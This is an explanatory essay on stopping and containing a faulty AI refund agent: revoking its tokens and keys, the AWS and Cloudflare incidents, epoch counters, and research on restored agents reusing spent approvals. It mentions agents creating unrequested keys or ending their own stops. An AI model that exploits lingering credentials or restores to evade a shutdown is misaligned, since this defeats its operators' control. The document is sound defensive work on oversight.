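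A precise number can also be badly wrong. After the overdose in Hamilton, the maker of the Therac-25 blamed a position switch, although its engineers could neither reproduce the failure nor find anything wrong with the switch. It then claimed that its repair had made the machine 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner think the figure may have come from multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components. Such a calculation leaves out the software, because software faults are hard to quantify. Eight months after the Hamilton overdose, there was another in Tyler. Anyone who had used the manufacturer's figure in the decision rule would have set p₁ close to zero and concluded that the machine was ready to return to service.

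The threshold is more useful than the estimate. The retailer can ask whether its reviewers could find anything in four hours that would lower the risk by 5 percentage points. If they can compare the ledger with the customers' account details and trace the errors to a corrupted table, they probably could. If they suspect the model but have no way to test that suspicion, four hours of review will achieve little, and the retailer will have to choose between leaving refunds with employees and accepting the risk.

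The calculation is weaker still when the harm is irreversible. A bank can often recover money sent to the wrong account, but the retailer can't undo the disclosure of a customer's home address. The retailer can end a delay at any time and may learn something while it waits, but the formula doesn't include these advantages. It also relies on averages, which suit a company that can absorb the occasional bad outcome. If a loss of $400,000 would bankrupt the retailer, a 5% chance of it is worse than a certain bill for $20,000, even though the average loss is the same. L may also omit harm to customers if the retailer counts only its own losses. For permissions that could cause irreversible harm or ruin the company, it seems better to require a review every time and to use the formula only for the others.

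### Circuit breakers and stops that stay

Software engineers have a standard design for automatic return called a *circuit breaker*, a program that sits between an application and a service it calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, named after those of an electrical switch.

- **Closed:** Requests pass through, and the breaker counts the failures. If there are too many within a set period, the breaker opens.
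- **Open:** The breaker refuses every request at once while a timer runs.
- **Half-open:** When the timer runs out, the breaker lets a limited number of trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes and resets its count. If any of them fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

This works well for temporary faults, such as an overloaded service or a slow connection. Refusing requests gives the service time to recover, and the limit on trial requests keeps a flood of traffic from making it fail again. If the timer is too short, the breaker keeps switching between refusing and allowing requests, and if it is too long, the breaker refuses requests after the fault has gone. Microsoft suggests starting with a wait of a few seconds and extending it to a few minutes if the fault persists.

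A circuit breaker would not have helped with the 40 refunds. The payment service accepted every one, so the breaker would have counted 40 successes and stayed closed. Forcing it open would have stopped refunds only briefly, because in Microsoft's design an administrator who does so also restarts the timer. When the timer ran out, the breaker would have let a few trial refunds through, the payment service would have accepted them, and the breaker would have closed. Polly, a code library that includes a circuit breaker, adds a fourth state called "isolated", in which the breaker blocks all operations until someone closes it manually. That state comes closest to the manual reset in machine safety.

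The retailer could improve the trial by checking where each refund went, but an agent that misdirects 2% of its refunds would still pass a five-refund trial about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). Each trial refund also sends real money, whereas a trial request to an overloaded service can be a harmless status check.

The choice therefore depends on whether a successful trial shows that the original problem has gone. The retailer might divide its failures as follows.

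| Failure | What a successful trial shows | How the agent returns |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service is too busy to answer | The service can handle requests again | Automatically, after a few trial requests |
| The agent's server loses power | The agent can run again | Automatically, with the permissions it still holds |
| The same overload stops the agent four times in a day | The fault has gone for now | After an employee has looked for the cause |
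| Refunds reach the wrong accounts | The payment service accepts refunds | After a review and a new grant |
| The agent creates a key that nobody requested | Nothing about why it did so | After a review, without the power to create keys |
| Nobody knows why the agent stopped | Nothing definite | After a review |

In the first two rows, nobody has withdrawn a permission, so an automatic return can't restore one. The agent should return automatically only after failures on the retailer's list, and stay stopped after any other failure. The evidence that a failure is on the list has to come from outside the agent, for example from the payment service's error messages, because an agent that could label its own stops could also end them.

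### Amazon's outage of October 2025

In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, restored its DynamoDB database service within hours of an outage but left the automation that caused the outage disabled for days. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB. Computers find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two programs manage these DNS records. The DNS Planner draws up plans for distributing traffic, and the DNS Enactor applies them. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in case one fails. On the night of 19 October, one copy fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had installed a much newer one. The old plan overwrote the new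 one, and a clean-up routine then deleted the old plan because of its age. This left DynamoDB's main name in Northern Virginia without an address, and the automation could not repair it.

The failure began at 11:48 PM Pacific time, and engineers had restored the records by 2:25 AM. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide, although only one region had failed. It said that before turning them back on, it would fix the race condition (a fault that depends on the order in which processes act) and add protections against applying incorrect plans.

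AWS has since turned the automation back on, according to a talk by Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Howard said that AWS had fixed the fault and validated the fix by 22 October, deployed it to the first region by 24 October, and had it in every region by 28 October, with the automation running again. AWS's written summary describes the restart as still to come, so the evidence for it is Howard's talk, and Kazuya warns that the transcript may contain errors.

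DynamoDB thus ran for about eight days without the programs that normally manage its DNS records. According to Howard, AWS could not necessarily add capacity during that time, but DynamoDB doesn't need to do so at short notice. Waiting did little harm because the designers had made it possible to freeze the system, and Howard advised other engineers to work out beforehand which parts of their systems they could freeze. When AWS finished disabling the automation, it did not yet know exactly what the fault was, only that the fault could strike any region at any time. When waiting does little harm and the possible loss is very large, the decision rule favours a stop even if the estimate of p₀ is rough.

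A successful trial would have been poor evidence for turning the automation back on because, Howard said, a test might run a million times without producing the fatal sequence of events. His team instead built a mathematical model of the system's possible states and compared it with the code in use. The original design was correct, but over the years the code had come to differ from it in small details. The team changed the code and repeated the comparison.

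In another part of the same outage, returning machines to service automatically made matters worse. AWS's Network Load Balancer distributes traffic among machines, removing a machine from service when it fails a health check and returning it when it passes the next one. That morning, AWS was putting new machines into service before their network settings had reached them, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed their checks. The constant switching overloaded the health checks and triggered an automatic failover, which removed even more capacity. Engineers disabled the failover at 9:36 AM and turned it back on at 2:09 PM, shortly after EC2, the AWS service that supplies the machines, had fully recovered. They probably turned it back on after only four and a half hours because they could see that the cause was gone.

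An AWS safeguard also missed a failure, for much the same reason that a circuit breaker would have missed the 40 refunds. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-data system whenever a request to that system failed. During the outage, the system kept responding, but with invalid data, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

### Objections to stops that stay

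Withholding control can be dangerous too. The load balancers removed healthy machines that customers needed, and the pilots of Flight 302 needed the electric trim they had switched off. The US Food and Drug Administration faced the same difficulty with the Therac-25. In February 1987, it asked the manufacturer to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine therapy. According to Leveson and Turner, the agency still allowed treatment, with extreme caution, for individual patients whose need outweighed the risk.

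The retailer can make similar exceptions by having an employee send an urgent refund while the agent stays stopped. The employee needs tools that work without the agent. Howard said that many of AWS's repair tools needed a working Enactor, the component that had broken. His team could have restored the service without those tools, but fixing some of them first was faster. If no substitute exists and every hour without the system does serious harm, the decision rule may favour returning control immediately. The objection is correct in such cases, and operators should build a substitute before they give a system that much control.

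Attackers could also trigger stops. If three complaints about wrong refunds are enough to stop the agent, a competitor or a prankster can file three, and a four-hour review at $5,000 an hour costs the retailer $20,000 each time. Automatic return would reduce that cost, but an attacker who already controlled the agent would then only have to wait two minutes after each stop. The retailer can instead require evidence that outsiders cannot easily fake, such as a mismatch in the payment ledger, and stop only the affected permission. It can also limit how much a single trigger can shut down. After the outage, AWS planned a similar limit on the capacity that one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. These measures reduce the damage but don't prevent every malicious stop, and a limit set too low could let a real incident continue.

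False alarms are a more familiar problem. In *The Operator Interface*, a supplement to their paper, Leveson and Turner quote a Therac-25 operator who had become insensitive to malfunctions because so many things stopped the machine, most of them unrelated to patient safety. Her instructors had also told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Designers can also weaken a check. Before the first machine was installed, operators complained that entering the treatment data took too long, so the manufacturer let them copy the data by pressing the return key repeatedly. That change played a part in several of the accidents.

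Letting harmless failures recover automatically reduces the number of false alarms that employees have to review. If 10 of the agent's 12 stops are overloads that end by themselves, employees review only the two in which something may be wrong. Refunds are then unavailable for about 8 hours and 20 minutes a year, an availability of about 99.9%. The benefit depends on the retailer classifying its failures correctly, so an employee should occasionally check a sample of the stops that ended automatically.

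A disruptive rule may also discourage people from declaring an incident. An engineer who notices three odd refunds knows that declaring one will halt refunds for hours and annoy several colleagues, so she may be tempted to call them a glitch and restart the agent. Leveson and Turner argue that a company should investigate any hint of a problem that might lead to an accident, and that the first phone call about a Therac-25 overdose should have set off an extensive investigation. That is harder to do if every hint leads to a disruptive shutdown.

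Halting only refunds makes the engineer less reluctant to report a problem, since at $1,000 an hour a mistaken report costs $4,000 instead of $20,000. The retailer can also have the payment service refuse further refunds from the agent after one goes to an account that doesn't belong to the customer on the order, whether or not anyone calls the event an incident. For problems that no such test would catch, any employee should be able to stop refunds without first proving that something is wrong, and the retailer should budget for some unnecessary stops. Managers with refund targets to meet should not decide whether a stop counts as an overload.

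## Removing every credential the system can still use

Once the retailer decides to keep the refund agent stopped, it has to find and disable everything that would still let the agent act. Deleting the agent's account often isn't enough. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), NIST tells responders to contain an incident, preserve its evidence, remove any remaining means of access and check restored systems before using them in production. NIST doesn't give an order for disabling individual credentials, so the order below combines its advice with guidance from cloud providers and from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

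1. Stop issuing credentials to the agent, and withdraw its permission to create keys.
2. Copy the evidence, such as access logs and lists of open sessions, to storage that the agent can't reach.
3. List everything the agent can still use, directly or through other programs.
4. Revoke each item at the service that accepts it, since a backup can bring back a copy that someone merely deleted.
5. Try the old credentials and confirm that every service refuses them.

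If the agent can still obtain credentials, the list of its credentials is out of date before anyone finishes it. The next step is to save the evidence, because revoking credentials can destroy some of it. Leon (2026) found in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* that Google's usage graph labels requests made with any deleted API key "UNKNOWN". After the retailer deleted three keys, it could no longer tell from that graph which of them someone was still trying to use.

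The payment service can refuse all refunds from the agent at 14:00, while employees are still copying logs. Google Cloud similarly offers a deny policy that blocks an account's live tokens but leaves the account in place for investigators. Investigators have little to gain from watching an agent continue to send money to the wrong people. Waiting can make sense when a human intruder has several ways in, because closing one warns the intruder to use the others. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory M365 Compromise* therefore puts detection and preparation before eviction. But NIST warns that a deliberate delay can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain further access in the meantime.

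Revoking a credential is different from *rotating* it, which means replacing it with a new one. To avoid outages, Google Cloud generally recommends creating the new credential, deploying it wherever programs need it, and only then revoking the old one. Following that procedure for the refund agent would give a stopped agent a working key, even though nobody had decided to restore its authority. The retailer should rotate only the credentials that other programs share with the agent, and give the replacements only to those programs.

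### What belongs on the list

| What to look for | Why it can outlast the agent's account | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Open sessions | An application may not check the account again during a session | Ends the session in each application |
| Refresh tokens | They can obtain new access tokens | Revokes them at the service that issued them |
| Shared accounts | Other programs need the same account | Changes the secret and withholds the new one from the agent |
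| Permissions delegated to other agents | Those agents have their own identities | Withdraws the delegation and cancels the task |
| Scheduled jobs | They may run under the scheduler's account | Suspends every job that the agent created or changed |
| Installed extensions | They use the access of the program that hosts them | Removes those that the agent installed |
| Accounts and keys that the agent created | They work independently of the agent's account | Disables them, including any that seem unused |

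Open sessions are easy to miss because two systems may each keep one. When someone signs in to an application through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID and the application each issue a session token. Entra ID can't directly revoke the application's token, and the application may never send the user back to Entra ID while that token is valid, so the retailer has to end the session in the application itself.

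Revoking a shared account's credentials affects every program that uses them. If five agents use one payment key, the retailer can't revoke it for the refund agent without giving the other four a new one, and somebody will be tempted to delay that. In guidance on agent identities from July 2026, Microsoft warns that shared secrets make revocation "slow and incomplete". It recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a shutdown mechanism that invalidates both credentials and tokens.

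Delegation is harder to undo. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can continue a delegated task after the agent that assigned it has changed its plan. They describe VERA, a system that records delegations as a graph and can revoke a single link. An agent with several delegations keeps its access as long as one independent path remains valid. Suppose the refund agent and a manager have each given a returns agent permission to send refunds. If the retailer revokes the refund agent's link, the returns agent can still send refunds on the manager's authority. This lets the returns agent continue its other work, but the refund agent may still be able to ask it for a refund, so the retailer also has to make the returns agent refuse those requests.

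Google Cloud advises searching the logs for accounts and keys created during the incident, and for actions in which the compromised identity impersonated another. For an AI agent, the search should probably go back further than the first wrong refund, because if the fault lies in the model, the agent may have created unwanted keys long before anyone noticed a problem. NIST also tells responders to look beyond the known targets, because a superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed elsewhere.

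Revoking an agent's access to data doesn't remove copies the agent has already made. If it copied customers' addresses into a file that another agent can read, withdrawing its permission to read orders doesn't delete that file.

### Why a deleted account can still have access

Many services accept an *access token*, a credential that a program attaches to each request. A self-contained token carries the holder's identity, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The service that receives it checks it locally, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains. Local checking is fast and doesn't depend on a central service, but a service that never contacts the issuer can't detect that someone has deleted the account.

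Suppose the refund agent received a 60-minute token at 13:50. The retailer deletes its account at 14:00, but the payment service checks only the signature and the expiry time, so the token works until 14:50. If the payment service also checks for revocations, and news of one takes 5 minutes to spread, the token fails by 14:05. In general,

end of access = the earlier of (expiry time) and (revocation time + time to spread)

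If the agent sends one $500 refund a minute, it could send another 50 refunds, worth $25,000, in the 50 minutes before its credential expires. Revoking the credential would limit that to 5 refunds, worth $2,500, because the revocation takes 5 minutes to spread.

Even the 14:50 limit holds only if the agent can't renew its access. A *refresh token* is a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. If the agent's refresh token still works at 14:50, the agent can get another access token that lasts until 15:50, and then another. Google Cloud warns that anyone holding a refresh token, or the private key of a service account (an account for a program), can keep requesting access tokens indefinitely.

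CISA's *Block and Reissue Tokens (CM0080)* (2025) recommends blocking or replacing refresh tokens and shortening the life of later access tokens, for example to 5 minutes. The token from 13:50 would still keep its original expiry time. A shorter life also gives little lasting protection if whoever obtained one token can obtain the next in the same way.

Disabling an account can stop its tokens at once, but only while the account stays disabled. Google Cloud can't revoke a service account's access tokens, though disabling the account blocks them. The tokens last up to 60 minutes by default and up to 12 hours if the customer has extended the limit. If an engineer enabled the agent's account again at 14:30, a token issued at 13:50 could work for another 20 minutes, or until 01:50 the next day if it had a 12-hour lifetime. Google Cloud therefore tells customers to wait at least 60 minutes before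 enabling the account again, or longer if they have extended the lifetime.

### Testing that the old credentials fail

Revocation can be slow even where the provider supports it. Leon, who works for the security company Aikido, deleted Google API keys in 10 trials, then sent three to five requests a second with each deleted key. The keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. A newer type of key for Google's Gemini models stopped working in about a minute, and service-account keys in about 5 seconds. Google first declined to treat the delay as a fault, then reopened the report as an urgent bug on 22 May 2026, so the delay may have changed since. Access tokens already obtained with a service-account key keep their own expiry times after the key is deleted.

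These results make a single refused request weak evidence. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another, depending on which servers had received the news. If each request has an independent 5% chance of success, twenty in a row will all fail about 36% of the time:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An engineer who tried the key twenty times would then have more than a one-in-three chance of wrongly concluding that it no longer worked. It's better to keep testing until the longest known delay has passed. Leon recommends treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's usage throughout. Ten trials can't establish the longest possible delay, but 30 minutes leaves some margin over the 23 he observed.

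The retailer also has to know why a service refused the test. If an engineer sends a refund request with an old key and a mistyped customer number, the payment service may refuse it because of the number, even if the key still works. To rule this out, the tester can send the same harmless request, such as a status query, with a valid key and with the old one. Only the valid key should work. An employee should run the test using a copy of the old key held in the evidence store, so that nobody has to give the credentials back to the agent.

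### Resetting the krbtgt password twice

Some credentials can produce others for an entire company. A Windows domain is a group of computers that share accounts, and users and programs sign in to it through a system called Kerberos. A server called a domain controller gives each of them a ticket, which they exchange for access to particular services. The domain controllers encrypt these tickets with a key derived from the password of an account called krbtgt. Anyone who obtains that key can forge a ticket, known as a golden ticket, and use it even after the company deletes their account. The retailer would need to deal with this risk if the refund agent, or code the agent deployed, could have read the key from a domain controller.

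The remedy is to reset the krbtgt password twice. The account stores its two most recent passwords, so the stolen one remains after the first reset and the second reset removes it.

| Stage | Passwords that the account remembers | Tickets made with K₀ |
|---|---|---|
| After the first reset | K₁ and K₀ | Still work |
| After the second reset | K₂ and K₁ | Fail |

Windows domains remember the previous krbtgt password so that people can keep working after a routine reset, but this also keeps forged tickets valid until a second reset. Samba, the software behind one of Amazon's directory services, doesn't keep the previous key, so a single reset makes every program obtain a new ticket, according to AWS's *Secure your Simple AD directory*. AWS recommends doing the reset outside business hours.

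Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires a 10-hour wait between the two resets of the KRBTGT password, because 10 hours is the default maximum lifetime of a ticket. If administrators first reset the password at 14:00, a legitimate ticket issued at 13:59 can last until 23:59. A second reset at 18:00 would invalidate that ticket while someone was still using it. Shaikh and Garg, two Microsoft engineers, report that resets can send every machine back to the domain controllers at once, and that some non-Windows programs can't get a new ticket until the old one expires. An organisation that has raised the maximum lifetime to 24 hours must wait more than 24 hours. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice (CM0050)* (2025) explains that the new password must also reach every domain controller before the second reset.

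The wait protects legitimate users, but tickets forged with K₀ also keep working until the second reset. Shaikh and Garg acknowledge that a 10-hour gap may bring no security benefit. They also warn that resetting the password alone probably won't keep a successful attacker out. If the intruder can still read keys from a domain controller, K₁ and K₂ are no safer than K₀ was, so administrators should close the other ways in first.

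### Cloudflare's four missed credentials

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, suffered a breach in November 2023 because it overlooked four credentials the month before. In October, an intruder had compromised Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and obtained credentials for Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare wrote at the time that its security team had quickly identified the "complete scope of compromise". In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas later acknowledged that, out of thousands of leaked credentials, the company had failed to rotate one service token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

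The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November. The next day, it used the token to pass Cloudflare's gateway, then used an account belonging to Smartsheet, a work-management application, to enter the company's internal wiki and bug database. That account had administrator rights over the database, and on 16 November the intruder used it to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep its access if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November, it used a plug-in to install a remote-control program on the server. The intruder also used another of the missed accounts to view 120 source code repositories and copy 76 of them to that server. The fourth credential led only to an isolated cloud environment without customer data.

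An automated alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November. The team deactivated the Smartsheet account at 16:35 and the account that the intruder had created at 17:23. The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning, 18 hours after the first deactivation, and staff removed the remote-control program at 11:59. This intruder was probably working for a government, but an AI agent with administrator rights could also create an account or install an extension.

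The belief that the four credentials were unused should have been a reason to revoke them. Revoking an unused credential disrupts nobody, and if the belief is wrong, people soon find out. Testing the credentials after the rotation would probably also have caught the mistake, because the four would still have worked. The intruder also read internal tickets about rotating secrets and the response to the Okta compromise, so the retailer should keep its list of credentials where the agent can't read it.

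After the November breach, Cloudflare rotated all of its production credentials, more than 5,000 of them. Prince and colleagues report that the company also examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. The most intensive work lasted until 5 January and occupied a large part of the technical staff. A company that replaces everything doesn't have to judge which credentials are in use, but few could do this after every incident. The retailer can apply the same rule on a smaller scale by revoking every credential that the refund agent could have used or created.

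### Choosing how services learn of a revocation

How quickly the retailer can remove access depends largely on decisions it made before the incident. There are three common designs.

| Design | Delay before refusal | What needs the central service | If that service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Up to the remaining lifetime | Each renewal | Existing credentials work until they expire, then all access stops |
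| A central revocation list, copied to each service | The time the list takes to spread | Each update | Services keep using their last copy and miss new revocations |
| An online check of every request | Almost none, if the central record is current | Every request | Services must refuse everyone or accept revoked credentials |

An outage of the central service can either stop legitimate work or let a revoked credential through. A company that uses a revocation list can have services refuse all requests once their copy of the list is more than, say, 15 minutes old, but then an outage also stops legitimate work.

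Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation notifies services of events such as an account being disabled. Because services don't have to wait for a token to expire, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, compared with a default of one hour. Programs then need fewer renewals, so they are less vulnerable to an outage. The notices can take up to 15 minutes to spread, according to Petri's *Understanding and Exploring Continuous Access Evaluation for Azure Active Directory*. Microsoft says the longer lifetime doesn't affect security, but Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) objects that this would be reasonable only if every application and client acted on the notices, and not all of them do. A service that ignored the notices would accept a 28-hour token issued to the agent at 13:50 until 17:50 the next day.

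The retailer can choose a different design for each permission. A token that lasts 15 minutes may be enough for reading orders. The payment service should check every refund request against the current permission and refuse it if the check is unavailable, because a refund can usually wait an hour.

Time limits also work less well for agents than for people, because an agent can do so much before a token expires. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, summarises work by Parakhin that compares limits on time with limits on the number of operations. If an agent performs v operations a minute and its token lasts another T minutes after revocation, it can perform up to v × T unauthorised operations. With 50 minutes left, an agent that sends one refund a minute could send 50, and one that sends ten a minute could send 500. If the token instead needs renewal after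 every 10 refunds, neither agent can send more than 10 after revocation. However, the faster agent has to renew its token every minute, so an outage of the central service would stop it within a minute.

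## Keeping removed permissions out of backups and checkpoints

By the evening of the incident, the retailer has revoked the refund agent's credentials and confirmed that every service refuses them. It still needs the agent's data back, but the only copies date from before 14:00 and accurately record that the agent could send refunds then. The mistake at 15:00 was to put those old permissions back into force. To avoid repeating it, the retailer should treat permissions in any saved state only as a record of what the agent could do in the past, and its services should accept only what a live record outside the restored system allows.

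Checkpoints need the same care, and agent frameworks often create them automatically. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes two common frameworks. A LangGraph application that resumes from a checkpoint keeps the state from before that point and reruns every later step, including tool calls. CrewAI by default saves a checkpoint whenever a task finishes, and the checkpoint can include the agents' memory. If the refund agent had received a manager's approval before the checkpoint, it may hold that approval again after resuming.

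Engineers can also restore the live record itself by mistake. HashiCorp says that restoring a snapshot in Vault, its program for storing secrets, overwrites the whole cluster's state with the snapshot's data. Any revocation made since the snapshot is then lost. This probably explains the reappearing single-use token in the Vault report that Zheng and colleagues cite. The token had been used to create the snapshot, so the snapshot probably captured it before Vault recorded it as spent. After the restore, nobody could revoke it.

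Vault can also load a snapshot and recover individual secrets from it without resetting everything else, as HashiCorp's *recover a secret* explains. The retailer can likewise restore the order data without changing the permissions table. If the table is damaged, the retailer can start with an empty one, because the agent needs a new grant for every permission anyway.

### The epoch check

An *epoch number* is a counter that the retailer raises at each incident so that services can refuse permissions issued before it. Suppose the refund agent's epoch is 7 on the morning of the incident.

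1. Months earlier, a manager granted the agent refunds of up to $500, and the permission service stamped the grant with epoch 7. Last night's backup contains a copy.
2. At 14:00, the retailer raises the epoch to 8 and sends the new number to the payment service.
3. At 15:00, an engineer restores the backup, and the agent holds its old grant again.
4. The agent requests a refund and presents the grant from epoch 7.
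5. The payment service compares 7 with 8 and refuses the request.

The check works even if the engineer doesn't know that the backup contains a permission. It also covers the key that the agent created at 13:50, which nobody has listed. That key carries either epoch 7 or no epoch, and the payment service should refuse it in either case.

The retailer should keep a separate epoch for each agent, since raising a single company-wide number would cancel every program's permissions at once. Permissions that the refund agent has passed to other agents should carry the refund agent's epoch, so that they lapse when its own permissions do. But a request may already be on its way when the retailer raises the number. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for certifying that nothing issued under a retired permission, including a transfer in progress, can still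 cause a protected service to accept an action.

A grant from the current epoch can still be the wrong one, so the epoch is only one part of the test. Let E be the agent's current epoch. When the agent requests an action and presents a grant g, the service accepts the request only if all of these hold:

- epoch(g) = E
- g is in the live record
- g covers the requested action and resource
- the current time is before g's expiry time
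- uses(g) < limit(g)

| Condition | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Current epoch | The $500 refund grant in last night's backup |
| Live grant | A grant from epoch 8 that a manager withdrew the next day |
| Matching action and resource | Approval to refund one order, presented for another |
| Not expired | A one-day grant that turns up in a checkpoint a week later |
| Not already used | A spent approval that the agent holds again after a rewind |

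The service has to read the epoch, the list of live grants and the count of uses from records that the agent can't change. It also has to check the count and increase it in a single step. Otherwise two copies of the agent could present the same approval at the same moment, and both checks would show it as unused.

### Fencing tokens

Distributed systems use the same idea to deal with programs that have lost a permission without detecting the loss. Programs that share a file often take turns using a lock with a time limit, called a lease. Kleppmann (2016) describes a client that obtains the lease and then freezes, for example while its software clears unused memory. The lease expires, and a second client takes over and writes to the file. The first client then resumes without detecting that its lease has expired, and overwrites the second client's work. Checking the clock just before writing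 doesn't prevent this, because the client may freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write request, as in one incident at GitHub where packets took about 90 seconds to arrive.

Kleppmann's remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that rises each time a client obtains the lease. The first client receives 33 and the second receives 34. When the first client's delayed write arrives with 33, the storage service rejects it because it has already processed a write with 34. Redlock, the locking method that Kleppmann criticises, can't support this check because it gives each client a unique random value, which doesn't show which client came later. Hazelcast, a data platform, includes fencing tokens in one of its locks.

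A restored agent is in much the same position as the frozen client. It resumes with last night's record of its permissions and can't tell from that record that the retailer has since withdrawn them. In both cases, the receiving service must therefore do the checking.

The retailer can't copy Kleppmann's example exactly. His storage service first receives token 34 with the second client's write, so it would have accepted 33 if the first client had resumed before then. After the incident, days may pass before anyone sends a refund under epoch 8, and the payment service would accept epoch 7 until then unless the retailer sent it the new number directly. That message takes time to spread, like any other revocation.

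### A counter that a restore cannot turn back

Suppose the retailer stores the counter, now at 8, in the same database that the engineer restores at 15:00. The restore sets the counter back to 7, and the old grant passes the check. The retailer therefore has to keep the counter where restoring the agent, the permissions table or the payment service can't overwrite it.

Security researchers have mostly studied the deliberate version of this problem, which they call a *rollback attack*. In *Memoir*, Parno, Lorch and colleagues describe an attacker who returns a password checker to an older state to undo a user's password change. The older state is genuine, so it passes encryption and signature checks. A common defence is a *monotonic counter*, usually in hardware, which can only increase. The program saves the counter's value with its state, and when it starts, it refuses any state whose value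 doesn't match the counter.

With this defence, if the computer crashes after the counter rises but before the new state reaches the disk, no saved state matches the counter and the program can never continue. Memoir solves this by keeping a short summary of the program's past requests in protected memory. After a crash, the program can repeat its last request but not substitute a different one. The program must be deterministic so that the repeat produces the same result and an attacker learns nothing from it.

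An AI agent doesn't meet that requirement. Zheng and colleagues note that small rounding differences in graphics processors can change a language model's output even at the setting meant to make it repeatable. The permission service is ordinary software and can meet the requirement. A crash is also less serious for the epoch than for Memoir's programs. If the power fails just after the retailer raises the epoch to 8, the agent has no valid grants, as the retailer intended, and a manager can issue new ones once the power is back.

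The hardware's speed and wear hardly matter for an epoch either. Parno and colleagues worked with security chips that were required to support only one counter increment every five seconds, and whose protected memory would last for about 100,000 writes. If an agent sent one refund a minute and each refund required a write, the memory would wear out in about 69 days. If it were written only once per incident, at one incident a day, it would last for more than 270 years. The retailer can therefore keep the epoch in hardware and count individual refunds in an ordinary database.

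*SvTPM* (2019) makes a similar separation for virtual machines. Restoring a machine from a snapshot could reset its count of failed password attempts and allow more guesses. The design keeps the count in a hardware counter, which the restore can't change, and copies it back to the machine at the end of the restore.

Kleppmann points out that a counter on one machine isn't enough for a service that must keep running, because the machine may fail, while independent counters on several machines diverge. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) designed ROTE so that several machines protect one another's counters. According to *ROTE* (2017), an attacker can defeat the system only by returning all the machines to their initial state. *CRISP* (2024) lists 1 to 15 milliseconds per operation for a group of four ROTE servers, compared with 60 to 250 for the counters in Intel's SGX secure processors. But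 ROTE keeps its counters in the machines' working memory, which *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes as less robust than hardware counters. Robustness seems more important than speed for a counter that changes only after an incident.

The retailer should test whichever counter it chooses by deliberately restoring an old state. *Hello Again* (2026) did this on nine computers with built-in protection for security data, and two failed to detect the old state.

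A defence that refuses every older state would also refuse the retailer's legitimate backups. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes REBOUND, a system that allows a return to an older version if current policy permits it. A signature shows that a backup is authentic, but it remains valid even if the company later bars that version. REBOUND therefore checks the current policy at each rollback and records who requested it and why, in a log that reveals tampering. In tests on software deployments, it added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to complex ones. Once investigators know when false account details entered the agent's memory, the retailer could use such a policy to bar every backup made since then.

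Burke and colleagues also note that most recent secure processors, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, have no trusted counters of their own. A company that uses these processors needs a separate security chip or a counter service.

### Approvals that the agent has already used

Raising the epoch cancels all grants from before the incident, but the agent may be restored again a month later, when it has new grants from epoch 8. The count of uses then matters most. Zheng and colleagues tested restored agents with and without a record of use. They ran the coding agent Claude Code on the language model Qwen3-32B and connected it to a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service. They placed each checkpoint after the agent had verified the task and before it did anything irreversible.

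To test whether a used approval could be reused, the researchers imagined an employee who gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data. After the agent deletes the data, the employee restores the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data.

All 10 restored runs made duplicate payments, and both attempts to reuse a spent approval succeeded where the service kept no record of use, but these samples are tiny. A true duplicate rate of only 0.74 would still produce ten out of ten about 5% of the time, as would a true reuse rate of 0.22 for two out of two. The sample size hardly matters for the approvals, because a service that checks only a signature has no information that would let it refuse a spent one. The payment result depends more on the set-up. The checkpoint was always just before the payment, so every restored agent still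 had a payment to make, and the result is weak evidence of how often restores cause duplicates in ordinary use.

Checking the resource would also have stopped the second deletion if the approval named the first customer. The payment service should therefore require each approval to state the order, the amount and the receiving account.

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a defence that keeps a record outside the agent of every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the record. If the two have the same purpose, ACRFence returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If they differ, for example in the recipient, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. If the agent is about to reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns it first. The researchers haven't implemented the design, and they acknowledge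 that the small model could make mistakes or be deceived. For refunds, a fixed rule that compares order numbers and amounts seems safer than a second language model.

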